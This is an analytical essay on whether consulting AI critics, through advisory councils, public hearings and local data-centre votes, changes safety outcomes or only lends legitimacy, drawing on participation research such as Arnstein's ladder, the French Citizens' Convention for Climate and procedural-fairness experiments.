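# Whether engaging critics of AI development changes safety outcomes or only adds legitimacy

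## The question, the parties and the two opposed arguments

Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the public bodies that regulate it, now deal regularly with people who think the technology is dangerous, unjust or moving too fast. Some of these critics sit on advisory councils. Others answer consultations, speak at planning meetings or, in dozens of American localities, vote on whether a data centre may be built. Observers disagree about whether this engagement makes AI safer. Some argue that it does, because critics have knowledge or blocking power that decision-makers must take into account. Others argue that it mostly makes decisions already taken easier to accept.

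Critics of AI development are people and groups who want it slowed, stopped, redirected or more tightly constrained, whatever harm concerns them most. Engagement means any dealing that lets them put their case to the decision-makers, from a comment form to a shared vote. Protests, leaks, lawsuits and public statements count instead as outside pressure, which works by making a decision harder to keep. The same people often use both. "Safer" can refer to a change in the text of a rule or policy, in the conduct of developers, or in the risk of harm itself. Changing the text does not guarantee a change in conduct or risk.

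### The critics

Some critics fear that AI systems will escape human control and kill people on a vast scale. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing about this danger in the early 2000s, and the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio share the concern. According to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, these critics long preferred technical research and quiet efforts to persuade elites over public campaigning. Many work at AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do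 not want a pause. They are critics only in the limited sense that they want someone to build the tools for slowing development.

Some critics of AI development campaign for a pause or a ban. About 200 people joined a march called Stop the AI Race in San Francisco in March 2026, while earlier American protests of this kind had drawn closer to 25. Its organiser, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he had chosen a demand company staff could support, a pause conditional on the other companies pausing too, rather than trying for the largest possible crowd. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports that hundreds joined a march in London in November called by the group Pause AI UK.

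Groups concerned with rights and labour start from harms they already see. The AI Now Institute, a research body that studies AI's social effects, objects to AI in settings such as immigration and policing. It wants teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected to drive decisions about where to use AI, including decisions never to use some systems. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labour movement, argues that AI worsens the harm employers' algorithmic systems were already doing to workers, and asks Congress to act. Unions can also limit AI through their contracts. Under the contract reached after the Hollywood strikes of 2023, studios may not use generative AI to replace writers.

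Another party is the neighbours of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists their worries as water and electricity demand, land, noise and the strain on local grids. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 inhabitants, hundreds came to a planning meeting that normally draws about three people, and over a hundred spoke against a billion-dollar project. The township imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI cites a count by the news site Heatmap of more than 25 American projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Of the projects that faced opposition, 40 per cent were cancelled.

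Critics of AI development disagree among themselves. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. It gathered over 30,000 signatures and an angry reply from researchers on bias and discrimination, who thought it gave speculative risks too much attention and existing harms too little. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of that quarrel to a disagreement about probability. One camp expects that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while the other thinks the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or zero. This disagreement leads to disputes over urgency, money and good faith. The camps' values differ too, since the first tends to count the interests of everyone, including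 future generations, while the second gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The paper treats both camps as stereotypes that overlap and leave many people out. It also finds that they share a good deal, including support for many of the same policies and a belief that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously.

The labour movement is also divided. Construction unions build the data centres that white-collar workers increasingly oppose, as Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that some unions have allied themselves with AI companies. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that talk of human extinction alienates some on the labour left. Local campaigners may also lose interest once a project moves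 away. After one developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north.

Critics do form alliances. In March 2026 the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups issued a joint declaration of 34 principles, which Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) summarises. Irreplaceable, the organiser of a "Freeze AI" walkout in October, listed a nurses' union, climate groups and campaigners against AI catastrophe as partners on its page *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. In November *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", drew more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026). One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, is best known for wanting AI development to go faster, so signing a statement against one company does not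 make someone a critic in the sense used above. Anyone who sets out to engage "the critics" must choose which ones, because a concession that satisfies a township may mean nothing to a researcher worried about loss of control.

### Who engages them, and on what terms

Every major AI laboratory now runs some form of public consultation, and the European Union's AI Act requires the involvement of stakeholders, according to *To be truly participative*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Legislatures take evidence from critics and sometimes adopt their language. In 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy with a section on safeguarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw the influence of people worried about catastrophe in that section, but doubted that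 they had slowed anything. Nearly two years after the roadmap, the Economic Policy Institute complained that the Senate had still not considered comprehensive legislation. Regulators and local planning bodies hold hearings. Hosts of international summits convene governments, companies and some outside groups, as the United Nations has done since July 2026 through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, finds that the people most exposed to harm are underrepresented at these meetings.

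These encounters differ greatly in how much power they transfer, and the standard way of sorting them comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). The paper drew on American programmes against urban poverty, above all Model Cities, a federal scheme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein had advised the government on citizen participation in that scheme and thought most of what was called participation was empty. The ladder has eight rungs, grouped into three bands.

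| Band | Rung | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | 1. Manipulation | Officials put citizens on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support |
| | 2. Therapy | Officials treat grievances as a defect in the people who hold them |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans; citizens have no channel for replying |
| | 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will heed them |
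| | 5. Placation | Citizens get an advisory role or a few seats; officials still decide |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions |
| | 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular programme |
| | 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme or institution |

The whole ladder measures delegated power in the broad sense, meaning the extent to which participants themselves determine the decision. Consultation in the everyday sense, where critics advise but the body that asked them keeps full control of the decision, covers both the fourth and fifth rungs.

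AI offers only a loose counterpart to the bottom band. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, formed a lobbying group called the American Infrastructure Alliance with the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank. Cawley (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* that the group's first job is to stop states from blocking AI data centres. If it succeeded, opponents would lose a forum in which they might have won, which is how it resembles the bottom band. It is not manipulation as Arnstein meant it, because a lobby does not pretend to invite residents in.

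OpenAI's expert council on well-being is a much better example of the middle band. Its members specialize in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, but OpenAI kept the final decision for itself, writing in its announcement of the council, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy dependency and that minors would get around the protections. By late March OpenAI had retreated from the plan (The Next Web, 2026). The purely advisory council got the outcome it wanted, but it is harder to tell whether it had influence, meaning that OpenAI would have decided otherwise without it, because the company was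 also struggling with an error-prone system for detecting users' ages.

Citizen power over AI exists mainly at the ballot box. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the results. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water a day. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding and belong on the consultation rung. Most of the 40 concern land use, so a company barred from one town can still train the same model elsewhere. Nearly two weeks after the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that Silicon Valley's pitch to the world about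 AI had missed the mark (Digital Journal, *OpenAI's Altman acknowledges public anger over data centers*, 2026).

Most engagement over AI falls well below that level. *To be truly participative* cites a review of 80 projects that set out to involve people in designing or overseeing AI systems, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation. Arnstein did not find much sharing of power in the Model Cities program either. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities had come to share significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because of angry demands from citizens, not on the city's initiative. On that record, engagement and outside pressure are hard to separate, since pressure often produced the better forms of engagement.

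Arnstein also listed what the ladder leaves out: neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, the real world might have 150 rungs, and the same practice, such as hiring poor residents, can be honest on one occasion and a way of buying silence on another. One can add that the ladder ranks power and not the quality of decisions, so a community in full control can still choose badly.

### The two arguments

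The sceptical argument runs as follows.

- **S1.** Whoever consults critics keeps the decision.
- **S2.** That decision-maker accepts only changes that cost it little.
- **S3.** The process still makes the decision more acceptable.
- **S4.** Greater acceptance weakens the pressure for costlier changes.
- So engagement adds legitimacy and little or no safety.

Legitimacy here means perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people think a decision was made fairly and are willing to accept it. Whether a handful of companies is entitled to make such decisions at all is a question of normative legitimacy, which opinion surveys cannot answer.

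Arnstein supplies much of the material for this argument. On the placation rung the powerful retain "the continued right to decide", which is S1. S1 alone is a weak objection to engagement, since a judge also keeps the decision and may still change their mind on hearing the case. S2 rules out that possibility. IHRB gives a reason to believe S2: competition and the scale of AI construction push companies to put speed and control ahead of deliberation, until they treat engagement as something to manage. For S3, Arnstein observed that participation without power lets those in charge claim "that all sides were considered", and *To be truly participative* describes the same use of "We consulted the community" to justify deploying AI systems. S4 is the strongest claim. If it holds, engagement can leave safety worse off than no engagement would have, because people who might have forced a larger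 change stop pressing for it. Arnstein reported that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant leaders to muzzle them. This is an early description of co-optation, in which a process absorbs opponents and weakens their opposition while the decision stays much the same.

Against this stands an argument with three premises.

- **E1.** Critics hold information, or a power to block, that deciders lack.
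- **E2.** Engagement lets this alter the decision.
- **E3.** Compromises accepted by those who could overturn them last longer.
- So engagement improves safety.

Information and blocking power work differently, and Arnstein describes a case of each. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices in local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two groups agreed, without threats from either side, to create credit institutions instead. In Philadelphia, the city called community leaders to a hasty meeting and asked them to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened to protest, won time to review the application, and came back with their own section on participation, which the city adopted word for word. The section gave the residents' organisation five of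 eleven seats on the policy committee and a say over every plan before it went to the city council, although the council kept a final veto under federal law.

E3 concerns what happens afterwards. In a partnership, as Arnstein defines it, neither side can change the ground rules alone. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements for data centres for a similar reason. They turn promises about the environment or local jobs into commitments that a community can enforce, provided it had the bargaining power to get them.

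E2 alone does not establish the conclusion, because changing a decision in response to critics makes it safer only if the critics were right, or right enough, about the harm. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, yet Understanding AI points out that data centres use little of it compared with factories or farms. A planning board that changed its decision only because of concerns about water would have prevented little harm.

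The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they can be true of different processes. The first may be true of an advisory panel asked about a product its owner badly wants to launch, and the second of a negotiation with people who can stop the project. Parts of both can also be true of a single case. In Denver, officials kept the decision, as in S1, but residents' knowledge still changed the plan. S2 and E2 directly contradict each other on whether a decision-maker will accept a change that requires giving something up, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a laboratory's expert council and a binding referendum.

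To say that engagement adds "only legitimacy" is to assume that how people regard a decision has no effect on how safe its results are. Both arguments are incompatible with that assumption. S4 is the claim that acceptance relieves the pressure for costly changes, which would harm safety. E3 is the claim that a limit on developers may survive a new government or a new chief executive if both the developers and their opponents have accepted it, which would improve safety. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what people have been persuaded to accept, because acceptance of a weak rule can keep out a better one, while acceptance of a strict rule makes it harder to repeal.

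## What it means for critics to change a safety outcome

Suppose critics persuade a legislature to make AI developers test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. The law may not change what developers do, because some already ran such tests, and others use their newest models inside the company for months and can leave the testing until just before the public launch. Even if every developer begins to test early and carefully, the risk of harm falls only if the tests catch the dangerous abilities and somebody then repairs or holds back the models that fail. A campaigner who calls the law a victory and an engineer who says that nothing is different can both be right, since the campaigner is talking about the law's text and the engineer about developers' conduct.

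Conduct can also change without any new text, as when OpenAI retreated from its "Adult Mode". A local change in conduct can leave the wider risk as it was. The data-centre developer in Matthews, North Carolina, took its plan elsewhere, which spared the town the noise and the load on the grid but did not reduce any danger from the models such centres train.

### Influence as a difference

At each level, influence is the difference between what the decision-maker did and what it would have done without the critics. In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer (2026) applied this test to six climate assemblies in Western Europe. These are mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Pfeffer's team traced 488 recommendations and counted one as influential only if a particular decision would not have been made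 at that time without it. A recommendation that brings a law forward by some years therefore passes the test, even if the law would have been passed eventually.

Most research has used an easier test, comparing recommendations with later policy documents and treating a match as a sign of influence. A review that Pfeffer cites found this method in 105 of 131 studies of mini-publics. But Vrydagh (2022) points out in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* that matching wording shows only a correlation. The method can greatly overstate influence. Berlin's government announced that it had taken up 43 of its climate assembly's 47 recommendations in full or in part, but Pfeffer's team found that two had changed a decision. Most of the recommendations without influence added little to what the city was already doing or planning.

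Critics look powerful when they ask for what the decision-maker already wants. For example, a company that plans to publish its safety tests anyway can consult people who favour publication and then report that it listened to them.

Critics also raise their success rate by asking for less. If a company agreed to the conditional pause that the Stop the AI Race march demanded, that would be little evidence of how it would have responded to a demand for an unconditional one. Some demands are never made at all. The French climate assembly left carbon taxation out of its report, not long after a fuel tax had set off the yellow vest protests, so no count of its rejected proposals includes a carbon tax.

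Decision-makers also make changes for reasons other than criticism. Dantscher (2026) argues in *Beyond Deliberative Idealism* that once a recommendation is issued, it competes with every other proposal, and its fate depends more on political support, advocacy, institutions and timing than on where it came from. "Adult Mode", where the advisers' opposition coincided with errors in age detection, shows a weakness in the counterfactual definition. If either alone would have stopped the launch, removing just one changes nothing, so the test assigns both an influence of zero. Asking whether the advisers made the retreat earlier or more likely avoids part of this problem but requires more detailed evidence.

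All of these can make critics look more influential than they are, except the case of two sufficient causes, where the test may understate their influence. Critics also get too little credit when they keep a bad proposal from appearing. Vrydagh's classification includes an "inhibiting" influence, which leads officials to abandon a plan. Pfeffer's team looked for it in all six assemblies and found no instance. But this category does not cover a company that never drafts a plan because it foresees an outcry, and a study that starts from written recommendations will not detect that effect.

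### The French convention, counted three ways

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known case of a government promising to act on such recommendations, and estimates of its success vary widely. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 citizens met over seven sessions to propose ways of cutting the country's carbon emissions by 40 per cent before 2030. These citizens were not campaigners, but climate assemblies push in the same direction as critics. Pfeffer's team judged two-thirds of the recommendations from the six assemblies more ambitious than government policy, and one less ambitious.

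President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into executive action. According to *Deliberating on Climate Action*, written by researchers who watched the debates, the members approved 149 measures and Macron committed to following 146. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) compared the proposals with the government's climate bill and executive measures, and found that the government accepted 10 per cent unchanged, weakened or otherwise modified 37 per cent and rejected 53 per cent. Macron refused a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit, and the bill left out a ban on advertising polluting products and a tax on heavy vehicles. At their last session, the members gave the government three out of ten.

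Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) reached a more favourable count later, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*. They found that 20 per cent of the recommendations had been implemented and another 51 per cent had been implemented in modified form. The government had favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones.

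Pfeffer's figure is 48 recommendations, or 33 per cent, and excludes whatever France would have done anyway. That exclusion probably explains only part of the gap between 33 per cent and the 71 per cent that Averchenkova and colleagues found implemented in some form, because the studies also ended their counts at different dates and used different standards of proof. France's result is by far the best of the six. The assemblies in Germany, Scotland and the United Kingdom changed no decision that Pfeffer's team could identify, and Austria's changed one.

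These percentages don't measure how much a modified proposal still achieves. A simple tally would count the convention's proposals on domestic flights and on building over open land equally, though the second fared better. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government cut the threshold to two and a half hours, so the ban covered only a few routes. The convention's proposal therefore changed the text of the law and what airlines did on those routes, but can't have done much to reduce emissions. The proposal on open land led to a law that requires France to halve the rate at which it builds over such land and to reach no net loss by 2050. One expert told Pfeffer's team that the recommendation had turned a long-lost battle between ministries into a victory.

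Not every rejection is a loss, either. Experts on the French case told Pfeffer's team that some proposals were vague and that others conflicted with the constitution or European law. According to Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, some people denounced the convention's limited effect as a betrayal, while others welcomed it as elected institutions resisting a body with no right to legislate. The 53 per cent also matters because ignoring advice can affect how fair the public thinks a decision was. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an experiment on this effect.

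### Which proposals get through

Most participatory processes don't have a president's promise or national press attention, as France's did. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied more routine ones in *Cherry-picking participation*. They sampled 39 processes that Spanish municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between 2007 and 2011, including strategic plans, advisory councils and participatory budgets, in which residents distribute a sum of public money. They took up to 20 proposals from each process and, in 2014, set out to learn what had become of them, using official documents, press reports and 162 interviews with officials, politicians and participants. They dropped the cases in which key informants contradicted each other, which left 571 proposals.

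Councils had fully implemented 36 per cent of the proposals, modified or partly implemented about 32 per cent, and rejected about 32 per cent. This is a better record than the usual suspicion of such exercises would predict. Whether a proposal succeeded depended on the proposal itself and, to a lesser degree, on the process that had produced it. The town's size, wealth and experience of participation made no detectable difference. The table gives the chances of full implementation predicted by the researchers' statistical model.

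| More favourable condition | Chance | Less favourable condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and civil servants both strongly support it | 46% | One or neither does | 17% |
| Low cost | 49% | High cost | 24% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | No outside funding | 31% |
| Fits existing practice | 42% | Challenges existing practice | 26% |
| Comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | Comes from another kind of process | 30% |
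| Process had facilitators, consultants and good information | 45% | Process had none of these | 24% |

Font and colleagues call this pattern cherry-picking. Councils take the proposals that are cheap, suit their own preferences and don't disrupt their habits. This supports premise S2 of the sceptical argument, that decision-makers accept only changes that demand little of them, but "only" is too strong. Councils fully adopted about a quarter of expensive proposals and one in six proposals that lacked firm support inside the council.

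The figures may make the councils look more responsive than they were. Badly run processes often left no records and so never entered the sample, and municipal staff supplied much of the information. Many of the proposals were also small. A demand that an AI company postpone its main product would be costly and unwelcome by nearly every measure in the table, but the Spanish data can't show how much less likely that makes it to succeed.

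Font and colleagues tracked what happened to proposals and did not try to measure net influence, but they remark that councils would probably have carried out many of the successful ones without any participation. If so, adoption is most common where influence is most doubtful, because a proposal with strong support inside the council already had a good chance. Critics can still change the result, however, when part of the decision-making body wants the same thing but keeps losing the argument for it. This happened with the French land law, where an official told Pfeffer's team that the convention had helped the ecology ministry win disputes it would probably have lost to the economy ministry.

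### A worked count

A hypothetical company receives 100 proposals from critics and adopts 10 of them intact, 6 of which it would have adopted anyway. The adoption rate is 10 per cent, but critics caused only 4 of the intact adoptions. They might also have influenced the company through proposals it modified or led it to drop some of its plans.

The 6 is the number of adoptions there would be if the critics did not exist. Someone deciding whether to engage them needs a different baseline, the number there would be if the company refused to meet them and they protested outside. If that number is 8, the critics' influence is still 4, but engagement accounts for only 2 of it. If it is 12, engaging the critics has lost 2 adoptions. This second case illustrates the sceptics' premise S4, that acceptance weakens the pressure for costlier changes.

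So far every proposal counts the same, which is plainly wrong if the aim is safety. Suppose the 4 proposals that the critics won were modest ones, such as a clearer warning label or a new address for complaints, and each removed one unit of risk, for a total of 4. A second company turns down everything of that sort but agrees, because of its critics, to hold back a powerful model until outside testers have finished with it, which removes 30 units. The second group of critics has a quarter of the first group's influence if we count proposals, but more than seven times as much if we weight them by risk. In general, the weighted measure adds up the risk reduction from each proposal that the company adopted because of the critics, and subtracts the reduction it lost from any proposal that it rejected because of them.

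Dilution matters more on this measure than on a simple count. If the second company weakens its commitment until it is a tenth as effective, 3 units remain, slightly less than the warning labels and similar changes achieved together. Some weights will be zero or negative, because critics can be wrong about a harm or its remedy. The weights also cannot always be added up, because two safeguards that catch the same failure are worth little more than one.

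Nobody has a unit of AI risk that would let them do this calculation for a real company. Climate policy has an obvious unit in tonnes of emissions, but even there Pfeffer's team used a three-point scale of ambition and left out expected emissions. A rough ranking can still show that none of the concessions on a long list would reduce risk much. Cost is a poor substitute for that ranking, because an expensive measure can be useless.

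### Evidence of influence

The dates of a demand and an announcement can show that influence was possible, but not that it happened. If critics asked for a measure in March and the company announced it in June, the company may have already settled on it in January. Critics who hear of a plan in advance also have a motive to demand it and then claim credit. Vrydagh therefore recommends using party programmes, published policy agendas and press interviews to record what decision-makers wanted before the process began, though these sources contain only the preferences that people were willing to state in public.

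Comparing successive drafts narrows down when a change was made. If a clause is missing from the version sent to critics but appears in the next one, the critics may have prompted it, or a lawyer or a rival's announcement may have. An author who expects to bargain can also make the first draft worse than intended, so as to have something to concede, and the difference between drafts then exaggerates what the critics achieved.

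Internal records, such as minutes and emails, are better evidence of why a company made a decision. They are the most likely place to find that nobody proposed a plan because everyone expected trouble, or that a department used outside criticism to win an argument. But outsiders see only a selection of these records, chosen by the company unless a court orders their release or someone leaks them. People who expect outsiders to read their minutes also write them with those readers in mind.

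Comparing similar cases can help show what would have happened without critics. Pfeffer's team points to Rosener's 1982 study of 1,816 public hearings, which followed nearly identical procedures and left systematic records. Citizens' input affected how often the authorities approved applications, regardless of what the agency's own staff had recommended. Such a study can establish an average effect, but not whether a particular objection changed a decision. There is no similarly uniform set of cases in AI. There are few leading companies, and they watch one another, so a company that no critic has approached may change its practice after seeing a competitor attacked. The comparison would then show no difference between the two companies, even though critics had influenced both. Critics also choose their targets, and if they choose companies where they expect to succeed, the comparison would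 overstate their effect.

The remaining option is to ask the people involved, who have interests of their own. Officials like to appear responsive, as Berlin's did, or immune to pressure. Campaigners need victories to show supporters and grievances to keep them active. Pfeffer's team treated a government's public statement that it had followed a recommendation as extremely weak evidence. They gave far more weight to insiders who could explain how a decision was made and whether it would have been the same without the assembly. Testimony is most persuasive when it runs against the speaker's interest, such as when a minister admits to having been forced or a campaigner concedes that the change was already on its way. Interviews can also reveal effects that don't appear in any list of proposals. Vrydagh used documents and interviews to study a panel of 40 Brussels residents who advised on transport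 in 2017, and found that it had helped make citizens' panels an established part of the regional parliament's work. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, class this kind of structural change as a separate consequence from agreement between a panel's advice and a decision.

These sources correct some of one another's errors when used together. But even with about 410 documents and testimony from 76 of the more than 450 experts it approached, Pfeffer's team could not tell whether 62 of the recommendations (13 per cent) had made any difference.

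## Whether consultation makes decisions more legitimate

Most people hear about a consultation from a short news item, if at all, and judge the decision on that, without studying the consultation as closely as Pfeffer's team did. Premise S3 of the sceptical argument holds that consultation makes these people readier to accept a decision, even one it did little to change. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to two randomly chosen groups, telling only one of them that citizens took part, and comparing their reactions.

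### Kinds of legitimacy

Lawyers call a rule legitimate if it is legally valid, and philosophers if it is morally justified (normative legitimacy). Social scientists, as Hirschl and Hudson note in *A Fair Process Matters* (2024), ask only whether people believe that it is legitimate (perceived legitimacy). A rule can have normative legitimacy without perceived legitimacy, or the reverse. If nine in ten people told a pollster that an AI company could release a dangerous model, the poll would show that most people accepted the risk, but not that the company was entitled to impose it on the tenth person or on people in other countries. Likewise, however popular France's climate convention was, people could still have objected that it had no right to legislate.

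Legitimacy can also come from different stages of a decision. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from letting the people affected take part, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort the research. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between input and output runs, including how open it is and whether officials answer for what they do. An AI company that consults critics about its safety rules could do well at one stage and badly at another. For example, it might invite a wide range of critics but show them nothing until the rules were final, and the rules might still work.

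Most experiments measure perceived legitimacy with a few survey questions, typically whether the process was fair, whether the respondent would accept the decision, and how much they trust the body that made it. Acceptance matters most for the sceptical argument because, according to S4, it relieves the pressure for more demanding changes. Perceived fairness doesn't guarantee acceptance, since someone can think a planning board treated everybody fairly and still fight its decision.

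### Why a fair hearing might persuade the losers

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker published the founding work of procedural fairness theory in 1975, and the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed it in a 1988 book. According to the theory, people judge how an authority reached a decision as well as the decision itself. If they think the authority acted fairly, they tend to feel morally obliged to accept the result, even when they wanted a different one. Germann and colleagues explain that this appeals to governments because every policy has losers, and the other way to make them comply is to punish or reward them, which can be expensive and morally doubtful.

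People tend to think a procedure is fairer if they had a chance to put their case, which researchers call the voice effect. Thibaut and Walker thought that people valued voice largely because it let them influence the result. Lind and Tyler put more weight on what people infer about their standing from being heard, since an authority that listens is treating them with respect.

These explanations lead to different expectations about advice that an authority ignores. If people value voice only for its influence, a hearing that visibly changes nothing should add nothing to legitimacy. If they value it as a sign of respect, the hearing might still help if the authority seems to have listened. Consulting people and then ignoring their advice might also do harm. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, argue that when a government makes the effort to set up a mini-public,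 people are more likely to expect it to follow the advice. If it refuses, they may conclude that it was insincere or doesn't care what citizens think.

Consultation can affect the general public only if people also value a hearing that somebody else received. This can happen in court, where lawyers speak for their clients. Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that members of a mini-public can play a similar role, because people outside see them as ordinary citizens who have studied the issue. An expert council that a company picks has a weaker claim to speak for anyone, so it would probably benefit less.

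### When authorities do what citizens choose

*Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) analysed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants in total. In all twelve, people thought a participatory process was fairer than one in which representatives decided alone, even when they disliked the outcome.

In one of the Dutch experiments, 796 people watched a cartoon film about a plan to open a centre for 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. In one version, the council discussed the plan and decided for itself. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed it, and the council did what most of them preferred. Involving the residents raised perceived fairness by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* reports effects from 0.07 to 0.27 across the twelve experiments. Nine of the twelve came from earlier Swedish work by Peter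 Esaiasson and colleagues, who used direct votes instead of forums. Some of their participants read about a local referendum. Others were in school classes that received about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party.

In these experiments people made the decision themselves, which is not strictly consultation. The Dutch council carried out the residents' choice, and a referendum or a class vote decides the outcome. On Arnstein's ladder, these experiments belong near the top, while most engagement over AI is near the middle.

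Getting one's way usually mattered more than the process. The appendix shows that a favourable outcome raised perceived fairness more than participation did in eight of the twelve experiments, less in three and equally in one. Kim and colleagues cite Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) for the finding that procedures affect how fair a decision seems, but that a favourable outcome remains the main source of legitimacy. In the Swedish experiments, a favourable outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. In a survey of 1,001 Swedish adults about a local ban on begging, a referendum made the decision seem fairer but did not detectably affect people's willingness to accept it. In two survey experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), Arnesen also found that people accepted a decision much more readily when it went their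 way, and that giving citizens influence over it generally made no difference.

Werner and Marien don't deny that outcomes matter. They argue that researchers should compare participation with the status quo, in which representatives decide, and that participation helps by that comparison. Esaiasson and colleagues asked how much a government can achieve by improving its procedures without changing its policy, and concluded that it can achieve little. An AI company in the same position might make a model's release a little more acceptable by consulting people about it, but it would probably gain more by changing the release in the way those people wanted.

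Kim and colleagues found that the benefits of participation extend to a younger democracy. They asked 2,083 South Korean adults about plans to build a public park and to merge local schools. Respondents who read that the decision came out of consultation with a citizens' forum rated the process as more legitimate, fair and appropriate than those who read that the authorities decided without the public. This held for both supporters and opponents of each plan. The effect was largest among people with strong anti-elite views and minimal among people with weak anti-elite views. The wording gave respondents reason to think that the forum had influenced the decision, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a forum has no influence.

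### When authorities ignore the advice

John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse studied the simplest case of ignored advice with a money game, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe. One player divided $20 between himself and a participant. Participants thought that chance had assigned the roles, but the other player was an associate of the researchers and always kept $17. Only some participants could speak to him before he decided. They thought him less fair and were less satisfied with the decision than the others, although everyone received the same $3. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that having a voice in such a situation is "not just neutral, it is deleterious". The player profits from ignoring what he hears, as an AI company often would if its critics asked for something expensive.

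Van Dijk and Lefevere tested the idea on public policy in the summer of 2020, with 3,102 respondents in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Respondents read invented newspaper articles in which the Flemish government asked 50 citizens chosen by lot how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the version. A comparison group read that the government had chosen two measures after internal discussion, with no mention of a citizens' panel.

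When the government followed the advice in full, perceived fairness was 0.64 points higher than in the comparison group on a seven-point scale, and acceptance was 0.45 points higher. When it rejected both recommendations, perceived fairness was 0.64 points lower and acceptance 0.53 points lower. Trust in the government changed less, falling by about a quarter of a point when the government ignored the advice.

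When the government adopted one recommendation out of two, support was between 0.15 and 0.32 points lower than if there had been no mini-public, depending on the question. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory, but it matters because partial adoption is common. They note that in eight out of ten of the Spanish processes that Font and colleagues studied, the council implemented some of the recommendations but not all.

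Another comparison group read that the government had consulted experts and interest groups widely before deciding. Of all the conditions in these experiments, this one most resembles how governments usually deal with organised critics. Replacing the first comparison group with this one barely changed the results, which implies that the two groups gave similar answers. A general statement that the government had consulted widely seems to have gained it very little.

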